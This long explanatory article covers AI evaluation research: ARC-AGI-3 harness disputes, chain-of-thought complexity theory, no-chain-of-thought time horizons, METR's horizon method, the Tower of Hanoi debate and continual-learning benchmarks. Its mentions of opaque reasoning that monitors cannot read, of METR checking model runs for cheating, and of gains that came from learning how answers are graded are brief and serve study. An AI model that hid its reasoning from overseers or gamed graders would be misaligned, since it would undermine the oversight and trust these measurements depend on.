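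Greg Kamradt, one of the researchers behind ARC-AGI-3, replied that a single bad result could be an isolated lapse, and that Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on a few ARC-AGI-3 games. Ning later agreed that the improvement on Witness was fairly broad, though small. Both explanations are probably partly true. The Witness results are for Opus 5, but Astra also came out months after the format became public, so the same doubt applies to its lead over Sol. Practice at similar games is much less of a problem when comparing harnesses, because Astra had the same training in both.

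### Which harness is fair

ARC Prize made its harness minimal to measure the intelligence of the model, not of the engineers who build software around it. It expects a future AGI to solve the games under these conditions. A single interface also lets it compare models from different companies.

Its worry about engineers is well founded. In tests with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game it played with a hand-crafted harness and 0% on an unfamiliar game. By Harding and Sharadin's reasoning, much of the skill in the first game belonged to the model and software together, and came from the people who wrote the software.

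OpenAI argues that no test measures a model alone. It trains its models to think in private and to see that thinking later in the conversation, and it runs them that way in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding tool. A harness that removes the reasoning therefore tests a product that OpenAI's customers don't use. OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but Firestone's rule that people and machines should face the same constraints supports its argument, because ARC Prize's human testers could remember what they had been thinking one move earlier.

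Chollet accepted most of this argument. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rejects harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark" and those that contain knowledge of its format, but accepts general settings that any customer can use. He conceded that using different settings for different companies makes the comparison less even, but thought this acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost. There was also a dispute over whether the earlier comparison was even. ARC Prize may have tested Sol through an older interface that lacked memory features Anthropic's interface already had, so Opus 5's lead over Sol in July may have been partly due to the set-up.

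Using the same interface for every model handicaps some more than others. A model that has learned to put its thinking into its visible replies loses little when the harness discards the rest, which may be why the gap is so much smaller for Claude Fable 5.2 than for Gemini 4 Argon. ARC Prize could answer that a general system should be able to adapt by writing down everything it needs when told in the prompt that only its notes will be kept.

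Astra invented a compact shorthand for its notes, using entries such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" to record a sequence of planned changes to coloured parts of a mechanism. At every setting, it still scored at least 34 points lower with the standard harness than with the adapter. The standard harness evidently measures a real weakness, but the weakness is in taking notes for a reader who doesn't remember writing them. It is strange to require this of an AI and not of the people it is compared with.

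Some kinds of help fall between general memory settings and software written for one game, such as a harness that lets a model play by writing and running Python code. Tufa Labs used one with a small public model, Qwen 3.6 27B, to win the first milestone prize in ARC Prize's competition for open-source systems. The harness deletes the oldest messages, much as the official one did for Sol, although the model can presumably keep information in Python variables. ARC Prize reports that the model played worse with hand-crafted tools than when it improvised. According to Faisal, the team later won the ARC-AGI-3 competition with a score of 72.56%. This is evidence that deleting old messages was not enough by itself to make a model fail.

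Alexis Fox and colleagues, who won first place for the best paper, saved everything the model had seen and done and let it search that history with code. A harness called PRO-LONG also keeps the history in an external log. Strands Agents, which makes software for building AI agents, says PRO-LONG used 4.2 to 5.8 times fewer billed tokens than more specialised harnesses with similar scores.

When ARC Prize ran Astra in PRO-LONG, the model wrote its own tools for each game. In a maze with guards, it first wrote a pathfinding program, then added one for combat and another for predicting where patrols would move. ARC Prize credits these results to the model and its tools together, since its human testers had no computer to program. That seems right, but the case is quite different from the Duke one because nobody gave Astra the maze solver, so most of the skill in it came from the model.

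### Chollet's forecasts and the question of AGI

Chollet, for years one of the best-known sceptics about language models, told Patel in 2025 that he had shortened his forecast for AGI from about ten years to about five, because models had begun to adapt to new problems while running. Results on ARC-AGI-3 have since contradicted a narrower forecast by his foundation, ARC Prize. Before the benchmark's launch, ARC Prize expected that even an AI able to solve the games would need many more actions than a person, because it would have to explore more. It now says that once a leading model understands how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do.

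OpenAI launched GPT-6 as the start of an AGI era and prominently cited the 99.9% score as evidence, The Next Web reports. ARC Prize called the result a major milestone but wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". It had already said at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that a near-perfect score would not be proof, so it did not change its standard after the result. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can, and the games cover a small part of that. Each game has fixed rules and a definite goal, and the same action in the same situation always has the same result, while an accountant's work has none of these features for long.

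The standard harness also keeps a model's notes for only one game, and the adapter keeps its reasoning for just as long, so neither tests whether a model gets better at a job over months. Faisal reports that ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require a model to come up with new ideas instead of working out somebody else's rules.

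## How much a model gains from more time to think

GPT-6 Astra hardly needed to think between moves in ARC-AGI-3 once it could remember what it had done. But on many other tasks, how much a model writes before answering matters a great deal, and computer scientists have proved part of the reason.

### What written steps add

A transformer passes each token through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer can use what the layers below it computed for every token so far, but it can't use results from the layers above it. A longer input therefore adds parallel computation but no sequential steps. Writing a token does add sequential steps, because the new token enters at the bottom of the stack and the layers can build on it.

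Some problems seem to need many steps in a row. Suppose someone lines up five cups and swaps pairs of them a thousand times. A person given the list of swaps would find the final order by updating the order after each swap. A model that has to answer at once can't do this, because it has far fewer than a thousand layers, and no known general shortcut fits in a fixed number of layers.

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how the length of the chain of thought affects what a transformer can compute. In the table, *n* is the length of the input.

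| Written steps | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in a small class called TC⁰, which probably excludes the cups |
| About log *n* | Little more, if anything |
| Proportional to *n* | Anything that requires keeping track of a fixed number of possible states, such as the order of the cups |
| Proportional to *n*² | Also whether a chain of transfers connects two bank accounts |
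| Any fixed power of *n* | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

The limits in the first two rows depend on conjectures that most complexity theorists believe but nobody has proved. For the other rows, Merrill and Sabharwal designed a transformer that imitates a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer, by writing one token for each step the machine takes. They showed that the transformer can find exactly what it last wrote at a given place on the machine's tape, using a lookup method built from parts close to those of an ordinary transformer. This weakens Gary Marcus's architectural objection, since a transformer that writes things down can, in principle, store a value and retrieve it without error. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reports that transformers can imitate any Turing machine if the length of the chain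 of thought is unlimited.

The theorems describe what a model could do with some setting of its weights, but they don't show that training will find that setting. The positive results also assume idealised attention and a slightly modified design. The theorems apply as inputs grow without limit, so a big enough model might still answer every case of ordinary size immediately. A polynomial number of steps can also be impractical, since *n*² is 10 billion for a ledger of 100,000 tokens.

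A model can also take the extra steps without writing words. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) discusses transformers that run the same layers repeatedly on their internal numbers before producing a token. Such a looped transformer can do any deterministic computation that chain of thought can, in the same number of rounds. The theory therefore supports giving models more steps in a row, which today's models usually get by writing.

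### Answering at once

In June 2026 researchers from Redwood Research and several other groups published *Think Fast*, a paper on how much models can do without a chain of thought. They were worried about reasoning that no human could read, but their results also help to show what written reasoning adds. They gave 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, over 30,000 questions from 43 benchmarks in areas such as maths, coding and tool use. They used prompts and restrictions on the output format to make the models answer immediately.

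*Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (Ward, Gould and Woodruff) measures task difficulty in two ways. The first is how long a person needs with a calculator, pencil and paper. The team had real human times for some benchmarks, ran small trials for others, and used estimates from Claude Opus 4.7 for the rest. The second is the fewest reasoning tokens o3-mini used in a successful attempt, out of eight tries.

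GPT-5.5 got about half right of the questions that take a person three minutes, or that take o3-mini 1,500 tokens. The human-time figure had doubled about every 373 days since 2019. Both estimates are uncertain. The 95% interval for the doubling time runs from 167 to 691 days, and the interval for GPT-5.5's three minutes runs from under a minute to about an hour.

These two figures also provide a check on Aschenbrenner's conversion of tokens into working time. He assumed 100 tokens a minute, but 1,500 tokens for three minutes is 500 a minute. At that rate, a million tokens is worth about 33 hours of work, less than a quarter of what his table implies. The comparison is crude because it relies on short questions and a small model from early 2025, but it suggests that months of thinking by a model would need several times more tokens than he expected.

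Ward and colleagues expected models to reach time horizons of about 7 minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030. GPT-6 Astra probably passed the 7-minute level in September 2026 and may have passed the 25-minute level too. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts its horizon between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The UK government's AISI got 30 minutes using only maths questions.

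The estimate for Astra depends heavily on an assumption. Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 benchmarks that the researchers reused, which left too few hard questions to show the task length at which its success rate falls to half. Fitting the usual curve to the short-answer questions gave 2.5 hours. The researchers thought this implausible, so they added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, assumed that Astra would fail all of them, and got 19 minutes. When one reader objected that nothing in the data justified the assumption, the researchers replied that Astra already did badly on some much shorter puzzles. Their reply is reasonable, but the result is still closer to an informed guess than a measurement. For an 80% success rate, the same method gives about a minute and a half.

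The gains over GPT-5.5 on individual benchmarks don't need this assumption, and some are very large:

| Test, with no chain of thought | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (rule-finding puzzles) | 28% | 92% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (harder puzzles of the same kind) | 1% | 55% |
| Following a chain of lookups | 63% | 100% |
| Competition maths | 39% | 77% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| KenKen (a number puzzle like sudoku) | 3% | 15% |

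Astra can do in one pass much of what earlier models could do only by reasoning at length. Training can therefore substitute for thinking time, as Jones found with Hex. Astra improved much less on Sudoku and KenKen, where a solver often has to try a number, follow the consequences and go back, which is hard to do without writing anything down. The ARC puzzles were public before Astra existed, though, so practice on similar material may account for part of its improvement on them.

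The researchers also tried giving Astra more computation without letting it write anything down. They added a list of numbers (1, 2, 3 and so on) after each question. The list contains no information, but the model can do extra work in parallel while processing it. A list of 500 numbers raised Astra's score in competition maths by 12 points, and 1,000 numbers did no better. On one set of strategy questions, a list of ten numbers lowered the score by 14 points. So more computation can help even when a model can't record intermediate results, but on these tests the benefit soon ran out.

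### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known measure of how much models can do *with* written reasoning is METR's 50% time horizon, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. *Think Fast* borrowed the method.

METR starts by paying professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do a set of tasks as fast as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of each task. A model then attempts every task six times inside a harness with tools, and METR checks the runs for cheating and for signs that the model ran out of tokens. Finally, METR fits a curve of the form

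P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

- *t* is the time a task takes a person.
- *h* is the model's time horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives 1/2.
- β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

If *h* is 8 hours and β is 1, the model should succeed on 80% of 2-hour tasks and 20% of 32-hour tasks. These hours measure how long the tasks take people, not how long the model works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. It also compares the human times to those of a new hire or a freelancer, because the people METR pays have never seen the project.

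In November 2026 METR published new figures based on longer and harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour for the best model in March 2025. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027 to its old rate of one doubling every seven months, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of computing budgets. That slowdown hasn't appeared so far.

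Long horizons are hard to measure because few people will spend days on a test. In January 2026, METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the others. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 as 5 to 66 hours. By May, METR warned that its old tasks could not give reliable figures above 16 hours, so it needed harder ones. METR's tasks are also tidier than most paid work, which a later section discusses.

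### Why the two horizons don't divide

The roughly 50-fold gap between METR's 27 hours and Astra's half an hour combines the effect of chain of thought with other differences between the studies. METR's models also had tools. They could run a program, read the error message and try again, while the models in *Think Fast* mostly had to give a short answer and stop. The studies also used different tasks and set their time scales using different people.

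An extra minute of human time doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty for a model. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AIs on 228 of METR's tasks and allowed difficulty to rise unevenly with human time. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take people about 2 minutes and tasks that take about 30. Getting from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than getting from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If the same is true of the questions in *Think Fast*, Astra's lead over GPT-5.5 is less impressive than the difference in minutes suggests.

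In *Think Fast*, time horizons measured without chain of thought took about twice as long to double as METR's original horizons, which were measured with it. Ward and colleagues attribute the difference to written reasoning, which they think has produced most of the progress since GPT-4. Their explanation was plausible for the models they tested, and it fits the improvement that Epoch AI found when reasoning models arrived. Astra's results make it less convincing for the latest models, whose ability to answer immediately has also jumped.

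### The same model with more tokens

AISI ran a cleaner test by giving the same models different token budgets for the same simulated cyber attacks, which require many steps. Models got further with more tokens, and the gains had not levelled off at the largest budgets AISI tried. Progress was roughly proportional to the logarithm of the budget, so each further gain of the same size required multiplying the number of tokens by about the same factor.

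Persistence helps with this kind of task because an attacker can try something, see whether it worked and try something else. The tokens in these tests were also used for commands and their results, not just for thinking. AISI's results are therefore good evidence that a small token budget can make a model look less capable than it is, but weaker evidence that thinking alone would have brought the same gains.

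### The Tower of Hanoi

The most heated argument about whether thinking time was the real limit concerned the Tower of Hanoi, a children's puzzle with three pegs and a stack of discs of different sizes. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With *N* discs, the shortest solution takes 2^*N* − 1 moves.

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple gave this puzzle and three others to the reasoning models of the time. The models did well with a few discs but almost always failed by about ten. As the puzzles got harder, the models wrote more reasoning at first, then less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the procedure for solving the puzzle barely helped. Many readers took this as proof that reasoning models don't really reason.

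Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, listing Anthropic's Claude Opus as co-author. His main point was that the models had to write out every move, and the full answer to a large puzzle wouldn't fit within the output limit. He later said he had written the reply partly as a joke and that it contained mistakes, but this point is easy to check. The table assumes ten tokens per move and compares the total with the 64,000 tokens Apple allowed Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The last column gives the chance of finishing without an error if the model gets each move right 99.9% of the time.

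| Discs | Moves | Tokens needed | Fits in 64,000? | Chance of no error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | Yes | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | Yes | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | Yes | 2% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | No | 0.03% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | No | Practically 0 |

With 15 discs, the models could not have succeeded however well they reasoned, because even at five tokens a move the answer would be about 164,000 tokens long, which is over the token budget. But the answer for ten discs needs less than a sixth of the budget, so the limit can't explain why the models were already failing there. Lawsen's reply therefore explains only the failures on the largest puzzles in Apple's graph.

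A small error rate explains much more of the failure. A model that gets 99.9% of moves right clearly knows how to solve the puzzle, but it will usually fail at ten discs if one mistake spoils the answer. This would also explain why giving the models the procedure didn't help, since their trouble was in carrying it out. The decline in reasoning is harder to interpret. Some models stopped after writing that the pattern continued, which could be a sensible refusal to write thousands of moves or a way of giving up.

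Lawsen also asked several models for a program that would print the solution for 15 discs, and they wrote one using fewer than 5,000 tokens. This shows that they could express the solution, but it is little evidence of reasoning because the program is in many textbooks. He was also right that some of Apple's river-crossing puzzles had no solution, and that Apple had counted failure on those against the models.

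### A million moves

Later in 2025, Meyerson and colleagues solved the puzzle with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* describes how they split the job into single moves. For each move, they gave the model the procedure, the current position and the previous move, and asked only for the next move and the resulting position. The software repeated each question until one answer led every other by a set number of votes. It discarded replies that were badly formatted or unusually long, because those were more likely to be wrong.

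Voting works so well because its power grows exponentially with the required lead. Suppose a model gets each move right with probability *p*, and the software accepts the first answer to lead by *k* votes. In the worst case, where all wrong votes agree with each other, the chance of accepting a wrong answer is

1 / (1 + (*p*/(1 − *p*))^*k*)

If *p* is 99% and *k* is 4, this is about 1 in 100 million. The chance of getting through a million moves without an error is then about 99%, while a model working alone would have practically no chance. This takes only about four calls per move instead of one. Meyerson and colleagues managed this with GPT-4.1 mini, a small model with no reasoning training.

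The result shows that an unreliable model can still complete a long chain of steps. It shows much less about the model's own reasoning, because people supplied the procedure and divided the work, and software kept track of the position. Voting also requires the model's errors to be fairly independent. If an accountant's system gets the purpose of a receipt wrong, asking it ten times may produce the same mistake each time, and the vote will then select the wrong answer.

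### Do errors compound?

Yann LeCun has made the general version of this argument in talks since 2023. He assumes that every token a model writes has a probability *e* of taking the answer off course, and that the model can never recover. The probability that an answer of *n* tokens stays correct is then (1 − *e*)^*n*. If *e* is 1%, that probability is about 37% for 100 tokens and 0.004% for 1,000. LeCun concluded that models that write one token at a time could not be made reliable without a major redesign.

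Errors do compound over a long task, as in the 50-step example discussed earlier, but this also means that a small gain in accuracy per step can greatly lengthen the task a model can finish. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha et al., 2025) calculates the effect. A model that is 99% accurate per step has an even chance of completing 69 steps, and raising its accuracy to 99.9% increases that to 693 steps. Someone who tests only single steps would see an improvement of less than one percentage point and could easily think that progress had stalled.

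They tested this with a task that needed no planning. A model received a dictionary that gave each word a number, and on every turn it had to look up some words and add their numbers to a running total. Larger models kept the total correct for many more turns, even when smaller ones were nearly perfect on the first turn. But accuracy per turn also fell as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers put deliberate errors into the record of earlier turns. The more errors the record contained, the more new ones the model made. Making the models larger did not solve this, so LeCun's formula was too optimistic for these models.

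Models that reasoned before each answer worked out each turn afresh and weren't thrown off by earlier mistakes. They could also complete far more steps in a single reply, with GPT-5 completing more than 1,000.

If a model can correct its errors, its chance of completing a long task depends on how often it leaves an error unrepaired. A model that makes an error on 1% of steps but catches and repairs nine out of ten of them leaves an error on only 0.1% of steps. This raises its chance of getting through 100 steps from 37% without correction to 90%. As with Kannegieter's worry about long projects, much depends on whether the model gets quick feedback on its mistakes.

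METR's data are also hard to reconcile with a constant risk of error at each step. If random slips caused most failures, a model's chances of success would be similar on all tasks of the same length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, METR found that it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. So the kind of task mattered at least as much as its length. On the tasks it always failed, another similar attempt was unlikely to help.

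### Where more thinking stops paying

Long reasoning can be wasteful on easy problems. Apple's researchers found that ordinary models matched or beat reasoning models on the smallest puzzles while using fewer tokens. The reasoning models often found the right answer early and then kept exploring wrong ones.

The highest settings of current models can also add little for their price. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 leads an index of intelligence tests by the firm Artificial Analysis at maximum effort, but ties with its rivals one setting lower. It adds that in most of OpenAI's comparisons, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models reach similar top scores, but OpenAI's do so at much lower prices. The number of tokens a model needs therefore depends partly on its training, and a high price is a poor indicator of good thinking.

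More time also does little for a model that can't recognise a good answer. METR asked models to design new tests of AI for its researchers to use, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A model could produce a hundred such designs overnight, but somebody would still have to check whether any of them were good.

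Even where extra thinking helps, it may cost more than paying a person. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October 2026, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. The top tenth each used at least $23,000 worth a day. At $150 an hour, the rate METR assumes for skilled technical work, $2,400 would pay for 16 hours of human labour. OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower than its prices, and its researchers evidently think the help is worth having. Asked what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, they gave a median answer of 30% of their team's computing power.

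METR has tried to measure what it calls the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an AI and a person achieve the same improvement for the same money. Beyond that budget, the person is better value. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the first test, which used a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR estimated that people spent about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, mostly on ideas that failed. Six AI models then tried to improve on an already highly optimised entry, with up to $10,000 each for computing and running costs. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%.

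The resulting expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300, the point at which a person became better value than the best model. METR considers its estimate of the human cost very uncertain. The test also did not include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, so the break-even point may already be much higher.

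## Whether stored notes can do the work of learning

More time to think can help a model with its current problem, but nothing carries over to the next one. Developers could try to train the model on each day's work, but they mostly let the system save notes instead. Researchers disagree about whether notes can do what training would.

### Why the weights stay fixed

The main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which new training damages old knowledge. Researchers described it as early as 1989, and a model with only two weights is enough to show how it happens.

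Suppose such a model predicts how many weeks a client will take to pay an invoice. Its two inputs are whether the invoice is large and whether the client is foreign, each recorded as 1 for yes and 0 for no. It multiplies each input by its weight and adds the results. Both weights start at 1, so the model predicts 2 weeks for a large invoice to a foreign client, which is correct.

The developer then trains it only on large invoices to domestic clients, who take 3 weeks. The model predicts 1 week, so the training algorithm raises the first weight until it reaches 3. It does not change the second weight, because the second input is 0 in all the new examples, so that weight has no effect on the error.

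| Weights | Prediction for foreign clients (correct answer: 2) | Prediction for domestic clients (correct answer: 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1, before the new training | 2 | 1 |
| 3 and 1, after the new training | 4 | 3 |
| 3 and −1, which the training never found | 2 | 3 |

The bottom row shows that the model has room for both lessons. The algorithm missed that solution because only the new examples counted towards the error. *A Brief Introduction to Continual Learning* gives the same explanation for large networks, where training on a new task changes the shared weights to reduce that task's error and nothing protects performance on the old task.

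If the developer had mixed some foreign invoices into the new training, the algorithm would have found the bottom row. Developers can also mix old data with new when they update a large model, without repeating the original training in full. But the method works better for a company that updates its model every few months than for a system that should learn from one afternoon's work.

IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* describes two other strategies. One slows changes to the weights that matter most for earlier skills, and the other adds capacity for new skills. A popular method of the second kind, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), freezes the model and trains a small set of extra weights. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* compares this to putting a sticky note in a cookbook, which works for small changes but wouldn't turn the cookbook into a motorcycle repair manual. The more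 firmly a method protects old knowledge, the less a model can usually learn, a trade-off known as the stability–plasticity dilemma.

Developers would have reasons to freeze a model's weights even if new training didn't make it forget. If a model learned from every conversation, users could teach it to behave badly. Gabe Goodhart, an IBM software architect, points out that people trust a system partly because it works today as it did yesterday. The computer scientist Yejin Choi has warned that safety tests done before release might no longer be valid if the model kept changing.

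### Memory outside the weights

The simplest way to give a model a memory is to keep everything in its context window. Models can pick up a pattern from examples in the window without any change to their weights, which researchers call in-context learning. Some windows now hold one to two million tokens. But longer histories take more computation to process, and models tend to use them less well.

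Retrieval gets around the limit by storing past material in a database. When a request arrives, the harness searches the database, by keyword or by similarity of meaning, and copies the best matches into the window. This works well when the request resembles the relevant material. If last year's useful lesson was about a different client and used different words, the search may miss it.

The model can also write notes for itself. Usually it keeps a short file that the harness loads into every session, and longer documents on disk to open when needed. Some notes are facts, such as which language a client prefers. Others, often called skills, are procedures. The model has to predict which information will be useful in a later session, when it will have no memory of the work.

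*Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), a survey of the field, counts both lasting improvements in the harness and changes to the weights as continual learning. This is sensible if the only aim is a system that gets better at its job, but it leaves open whether notes can produce every kind of improvement.

### Memory inside the weights

Researchers have tried to make weight updates more selective. In 2025, Lin and colleagues introduced sparse memory fine-tuning, which uses a model with a large table of memory slots, only a few of which are active for any token. Training on new text changes only the slots that the text uses much more than ordinary text does. After a model learned a set of new facts, its score on an older question set fell by 89% with ordinary fine-tuning, 71% with LoRA and 11% with the sparse method.

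Another approach is to have the model write its own training data. In SEAL, a system by Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), a model reads a passage and writes out what follows from it, and the developers then train the model on what it wrote. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for writing text that leads to better answers later. When asked about a passage it could no longer see, the model got 33.5% right after training on the passage alone and 47.0% after training on text it wrote after this reinforcement learning. Repeated updates still made it forget earlier passages.

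Google's Nested Learning, published in November 2025, changes the architecture so that some parts of a network update quickly and others slowly. The fast parts store recent information, and the slow parts preserve older knowledge. Google built a model called Hope this way, and it beat standard transformers on several tests of language modelling and common sense. In one experiment, the researchers taught models two rare languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. With ordinary in-context learning, the models lost much of the first language after being taught the second. Adding layers that update at different speeds recovered most of it.

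The language experiment is the most interesting result because translation is a skill, whereas the tests of sparse memory and SEAL mostly measured knowledge of facts. But Hope had at most 1.3 billion weights, while the magazine Transformer quotes an estimate of a trillion for Gemini 3 Pro. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the magazine that Nested Learning was no breakthrough and probably just made a model forget a little less. He objected that people still have to feed such systems neatly packaged data, whereas a person at work has to notice what is worth learning. Ali Behrouz, the paper's lead author, also doubted that his method was enough.

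### Notes against training on the same model

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (July 2026) compares both kinds of memory directly. The researchers applied eight methods in stages to one small model, Qwen3-8B, and tested it after each stage on old and new material. Two methods, GEPA and ACE, only rewrite the instructions or notes the model receives. Most of the others change its weights.

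One experiment taught the model to use tools, then to answer financial questions, then to answer biology questions. GEPA raised the financial score by almost 40%, but nearly all of the gain disappeared after the biology stage. Lessons stored as notes can evidently be forgotten too, because GEPA keeps revising a single set of instructions. Only SDFT, a form of self-distillation, finished with all three scores at or above their starting values. It trains the model on new material while pulling its answers towards those of its previous version.

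The result was nearly the reverse for changing facts. The researchers took facts that had changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia and tested whether the model learned the new versions without losing facts that had stayed the same. GEPA did best on the changed facts, although its score for unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1. SDFT's score for unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, gave smaller gains on the changed facts but lowered the score for unchanged facts less.

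In a third experiment, the model read companies' annual reports and predicted whether their shares would rise or fall over the next 30 days. After training on reports up to 2020, SDFT was about 62% accurate on later years, while the methods that rewrote instructions got worse on those years. This is weak evidence of skill, since a model can do well in a rising market just by learning to predict rises.

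The last experiment used chains of email tasks, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to a message. Notes raised a larger model's success on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%. Qwen3-8B, which had failed every chain longer than one step, reached 40.0% on three-step chains after training on a stronger model's successful attempts. This is the study's clearest sign of new ability. But the two gains can't be compared fairly, because the notes went to a different model and Qwen3-8B didn't learn from its own experience.

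The researchers conclude that notes alone are not enough in most of these situations. This conclusion is fair for Qwen3-8B, which they ran without written reasoning, but a small model may be unusually bad at writing and using notes.

### Separating improvement from initial ability

A strong model can score well on a series of tasks without learning anything along the way. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, deal with this by running every system twice, once with its memory and once with the memory wiped before each task. They calculate

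gain = (*m* − *w*) / (*M* − *w*)

- *m* is the system's average score with memory.
- *w* is its average score with the memory wiped.
- *M* is the highest possible score.

If a system scores 0.40 out of 1 without memory and 0.55 with it, its gain is 25%, because memory added 0.15 of the 0.60 points that separated the system from a perfect score.

The benchmark has six kinds of task. In one, a model answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database, where table names are misleading and prices are in cents for some products and dollars for others. The model scores higher if it uses fewer test queries. Halfway through, the database changes, so some of what the model has learned becomes false. Experts checked that earlier tasks contained lessons for later ones.

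| Kind of memory | Gain, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gain, GPT-5.4 | Gain, Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history in the context window | 25.4% | 20.1% | 6.2% |
| Notepad the model writes itself | 18.2% | 7.8% | 9.4% |
| Mem0, which extracts and retrieves memories automatically | – | 20.2% | – |
| ACE, which maintains a playbook | – | 8.6% | – |
| The company's own coding agent, which summarises long histories | 23.9% | 14.6% | – |

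Keeping the full history had the best overall result, and Asawa and colleagues emphasise that it did better than systems designed for memory. But it did not come out ahead with every model. Mem0 matched it with GPT-5.4, and the notepad did slightly better with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The margins of error are also several points wide.

Most of what a system could learn here was factual, such as which radio channels exist or how a database stores prices. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best performer, learned most clearly when predicting sales and mapping radio channels. It improved little at poker or in an unfamiliar codebase, and learned almost nothing from a series of medical studies full of misleading correlations, where judgement mattered more than remembering facts. This fits the view that notes carry facts better than skills. But nobody tested a method that changes the model's weights, and such a method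 might also have failed on the medical studies.

Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested written skills more directly in *ContinualSkillBench*. They gave models 100 tasks in each of five fields, ordered so that earlier tasks gave practice for later ones, with feedback after each task. In three of the fields, they compared a model whose memory they wiped before each task, a model that kept the history and feedback, and a model that also wrote and revised a library of procedures. The average score across those fields and two models was 0.47 with no memory and 0.57 with the history, with or without the library.

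Experience helped a good deal, but writing it up as skills added nothing on average. The skill library helped when a task called for a reusable procedure or a precise output format. The older GPT-4o wrote more skills than the stronger models but reused them less. Some of the improvement may also have come from learning how answers were graded. In healthcare, GPT-5.3-Codex went from 32% to 86% on questions that required an exact match, but only from 0.40 to 0.52 on open-ended answers.

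### Agents that remember and still fail

Several memory systems now get nearly perfect scores on tests that ask what someone said in an old conversation. *MemoryArena* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether such systems can also use what they remember. Its tasks span several sessions, and later sessions depend on earlier ones. For example, a shopper who bought a television in one session has to buy a stand that fits it in another. In the travel tasks, new people keep joining a trip and asking for things like dinner with Rebecca on the second day, or a hotel rated at least two levels above hers.

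The table shows how often GPT-5-mini completed a whole task with each kind of memory. The last two columns are averages over several systems.

| Task | Full history | Retrieval | Dedicated memory systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping for items that fit together | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Group travel planning | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Web search with added conditions | 6% | 19% | 15% |
| Research mathematics in linked steps | 21% | 23% | 16% |
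| Physics in linked steps | 50% | 48% | 33% |

Memory systems helped most in web search, where a single session could exceed 120,000 tokens and the full history became unwieldy. They helped there by retrieving stored facts. On the other tasks, summarising or restructuring the history mostly did no better than leaving it unchanged.

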